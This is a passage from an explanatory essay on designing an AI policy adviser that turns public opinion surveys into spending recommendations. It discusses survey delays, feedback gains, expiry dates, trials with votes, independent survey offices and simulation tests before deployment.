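An adviser using the average would have recommended milder restrictions in 2024, but in 2026 it would still be responding to the high 2024 figure. Averaging delays the adviser's response and can also hide the public's reaction, as it may have done in Hartley and Russett's research on defense.

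A household thermostat ignores small temperature gaps so that the furnace doesn't keep switching on and off. An adviser could likewise act only when net support has changed by more than the survey's margin of error. But small mistakes can then become permanent. In the health care example with a gain of 0.5 and year-old surveys, spending peaks 5 billion above the public's ideal. If the adviser ignores gaps of less than 6 billion, spending will stay there. Ignoring small gaps also doesn't prevent large swings. With a gain of 1, the measured gap is always either zero or 20 billion, so spending continues to cycle between 80 billion and 120 billion.

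That cycle would stop if the adviser waited for a survey that shows the effect of the last change before recommending another. Suppose spending rises from 80 billion to 100 billion on the adviser's recommendation. The next year, the latest survey is still from when spending was 80 billion, so the adviser makes no recommendation. A year later, the new survey shows that people are content, and spending stays at 100 billion.

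Waiting is harder when nobody knows how long the reaction takes. People seem to react to the defense budget within weeks, while support for Stockholm's congestion charge kept rising for about two years. A government also cannot wait two years during an epidemic, so it would need an exception for emergencies. Officials could misuse that exception to act on any poll they liked.

### Expiry dates, trials and votes

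A law can set a date for a policy to end unless the legislature renews it. This makes officials consider the public's reaction and prevents a policy from surviving only because nobody has reviewed it. But the deadline can also cause a swing. If a government raised health spending from 80 billion to 100 billion and the increase expired because the legislature was deadlocked, spending would fall by 20 billion at once, even if the public was content.

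People may also react differently to a policy they expect to end. Lucas used the example of a temporary income tax increase. People who know it will end can save less for a while, so they cut their spending by less than they would for a permanent increase. Similarly, few drivers would sell their car or move house because of a six-month road charge. A short trial can therefore give a misleading picture of the long-term effects.

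A trial followed by a vote, as in Stockholm, is still the best way to let people judge a policy from experience. Officials should set the date of the vote before the trial starts, so that neither they nor the adviser can choose the most favorable moment. However, the method is expensive and works only for policies that a government can undo, such as road tolls. A city cannot easily recover the money it spent on a new railway.

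### Independent measurement

The people who run an AI adviser should not also control the surveys used to evaluate it. The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates, but other agencies measure inflation and unemployment, so the Fed cannot improve its record by changing the measurements. An independent office could similarly measure public opinion. It would choose the questions and survey dates in advance, ask what level of a policy people want as well as whether they want more or less of it, and publish the results.

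Publishing the data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Gilens made his data public and described his methods so precisely that, more than a decade later, Enns could reproduce the numerical results and find the problem.

Using an independent office makes surveys slower and less flexible. The office may refuse to add a question the adviser needs, or keep using an outdated one so that results remain comparable. Governments can also pressure the office, so it needs secure funding and leaders whom ministers cannot easily dismiss.

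### A test before deployment

Designers can test an adviser on simulated publics that react in different ways before a government uses it. Central banks have a precedent for such tests. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a method for simulating monetary policies while letting people's expectations respond, and applies it to two models of the American economy. Castañeda and Guerrero simulated governments that divide budgets among officials, who gradually learn how much corruption they can get away with. In these simulations, policies designed with this learning in mind reduced corruption more, on average, than policies that ignored it.

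For an AI policy adviser, the test should include at least three kinds of public:

- **Thermostatic:** the ideal level stays the same.
- **Reinforcing:** each year the ideal moves toward current policy by a fifth of the gap between them.
- **Hostile:** each year the ideal moves away from current policy by a fifth of the gap.

The table shows the gains at which policy eventually settles with each public.

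| Simulated public | Fresh surveys | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic | Below 2 | Below 1 | Below 0.45 |
| Reinforcing | Below 1.8 | Below 1 | Below 0.53 |
| Hostile | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.37 |

A gain of 0.5 works with fresh surveys but fails with two of the three publics if the delay is three years. A gain of 0.1 is too low for the hostile public, whose demands grow faster than the adviser can meet them. With a gain of 0.3, policy settles in all nine cases.

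Settling is not enough, though, so designers should write down what counts as failure before they run the test. For health spending that starts at 80 billion, with a public that wants 100 billion, they might choose these signs:

1. Any swing is larger than the one before it.
2. After ten years, spending is still changing by more than 1 billion a year.
3. Spending settles more than 10 billion away from what people originally wanted.

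With fresh surveys and a gain of 0.3, the hostile public triggers the second and third signs. After a decade, spending is still rising by about 2 billion a year, and it eventually settles at 140 billion. With a gain of 0.9, spending would settle at about 106 billion, but it would swing more and more widely if the surveys were three years old. No single gain passes every test, so the designers would have to guarantee fresh surveys before using the higher gain.

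Other simulated publics can test for problems that these three miss. One might not notice budget changes of less than 2%, and another might exaggerate its demands after learning that surveys determine spending. Another could react to the president's party even when policy stays the same. To represent cultural change on issues such as gay rights, the test should also include a public whose ideal keeps rising. If the ideal rises by 3 billion a year, an adviser with a gain of 0.3 will stay 10 billion behind it.

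Designers should specify these reactions with equations instead of relying only on language models, which often fail to reproduce changes in real opinion. The test can still miss reactions that nobody thought to include, so the government should watch for the same signs of failure once the adviser is in use and decide in advance how to respond. For example, it could hold spending at the level the legislature last approved until people outside the project find the cause.
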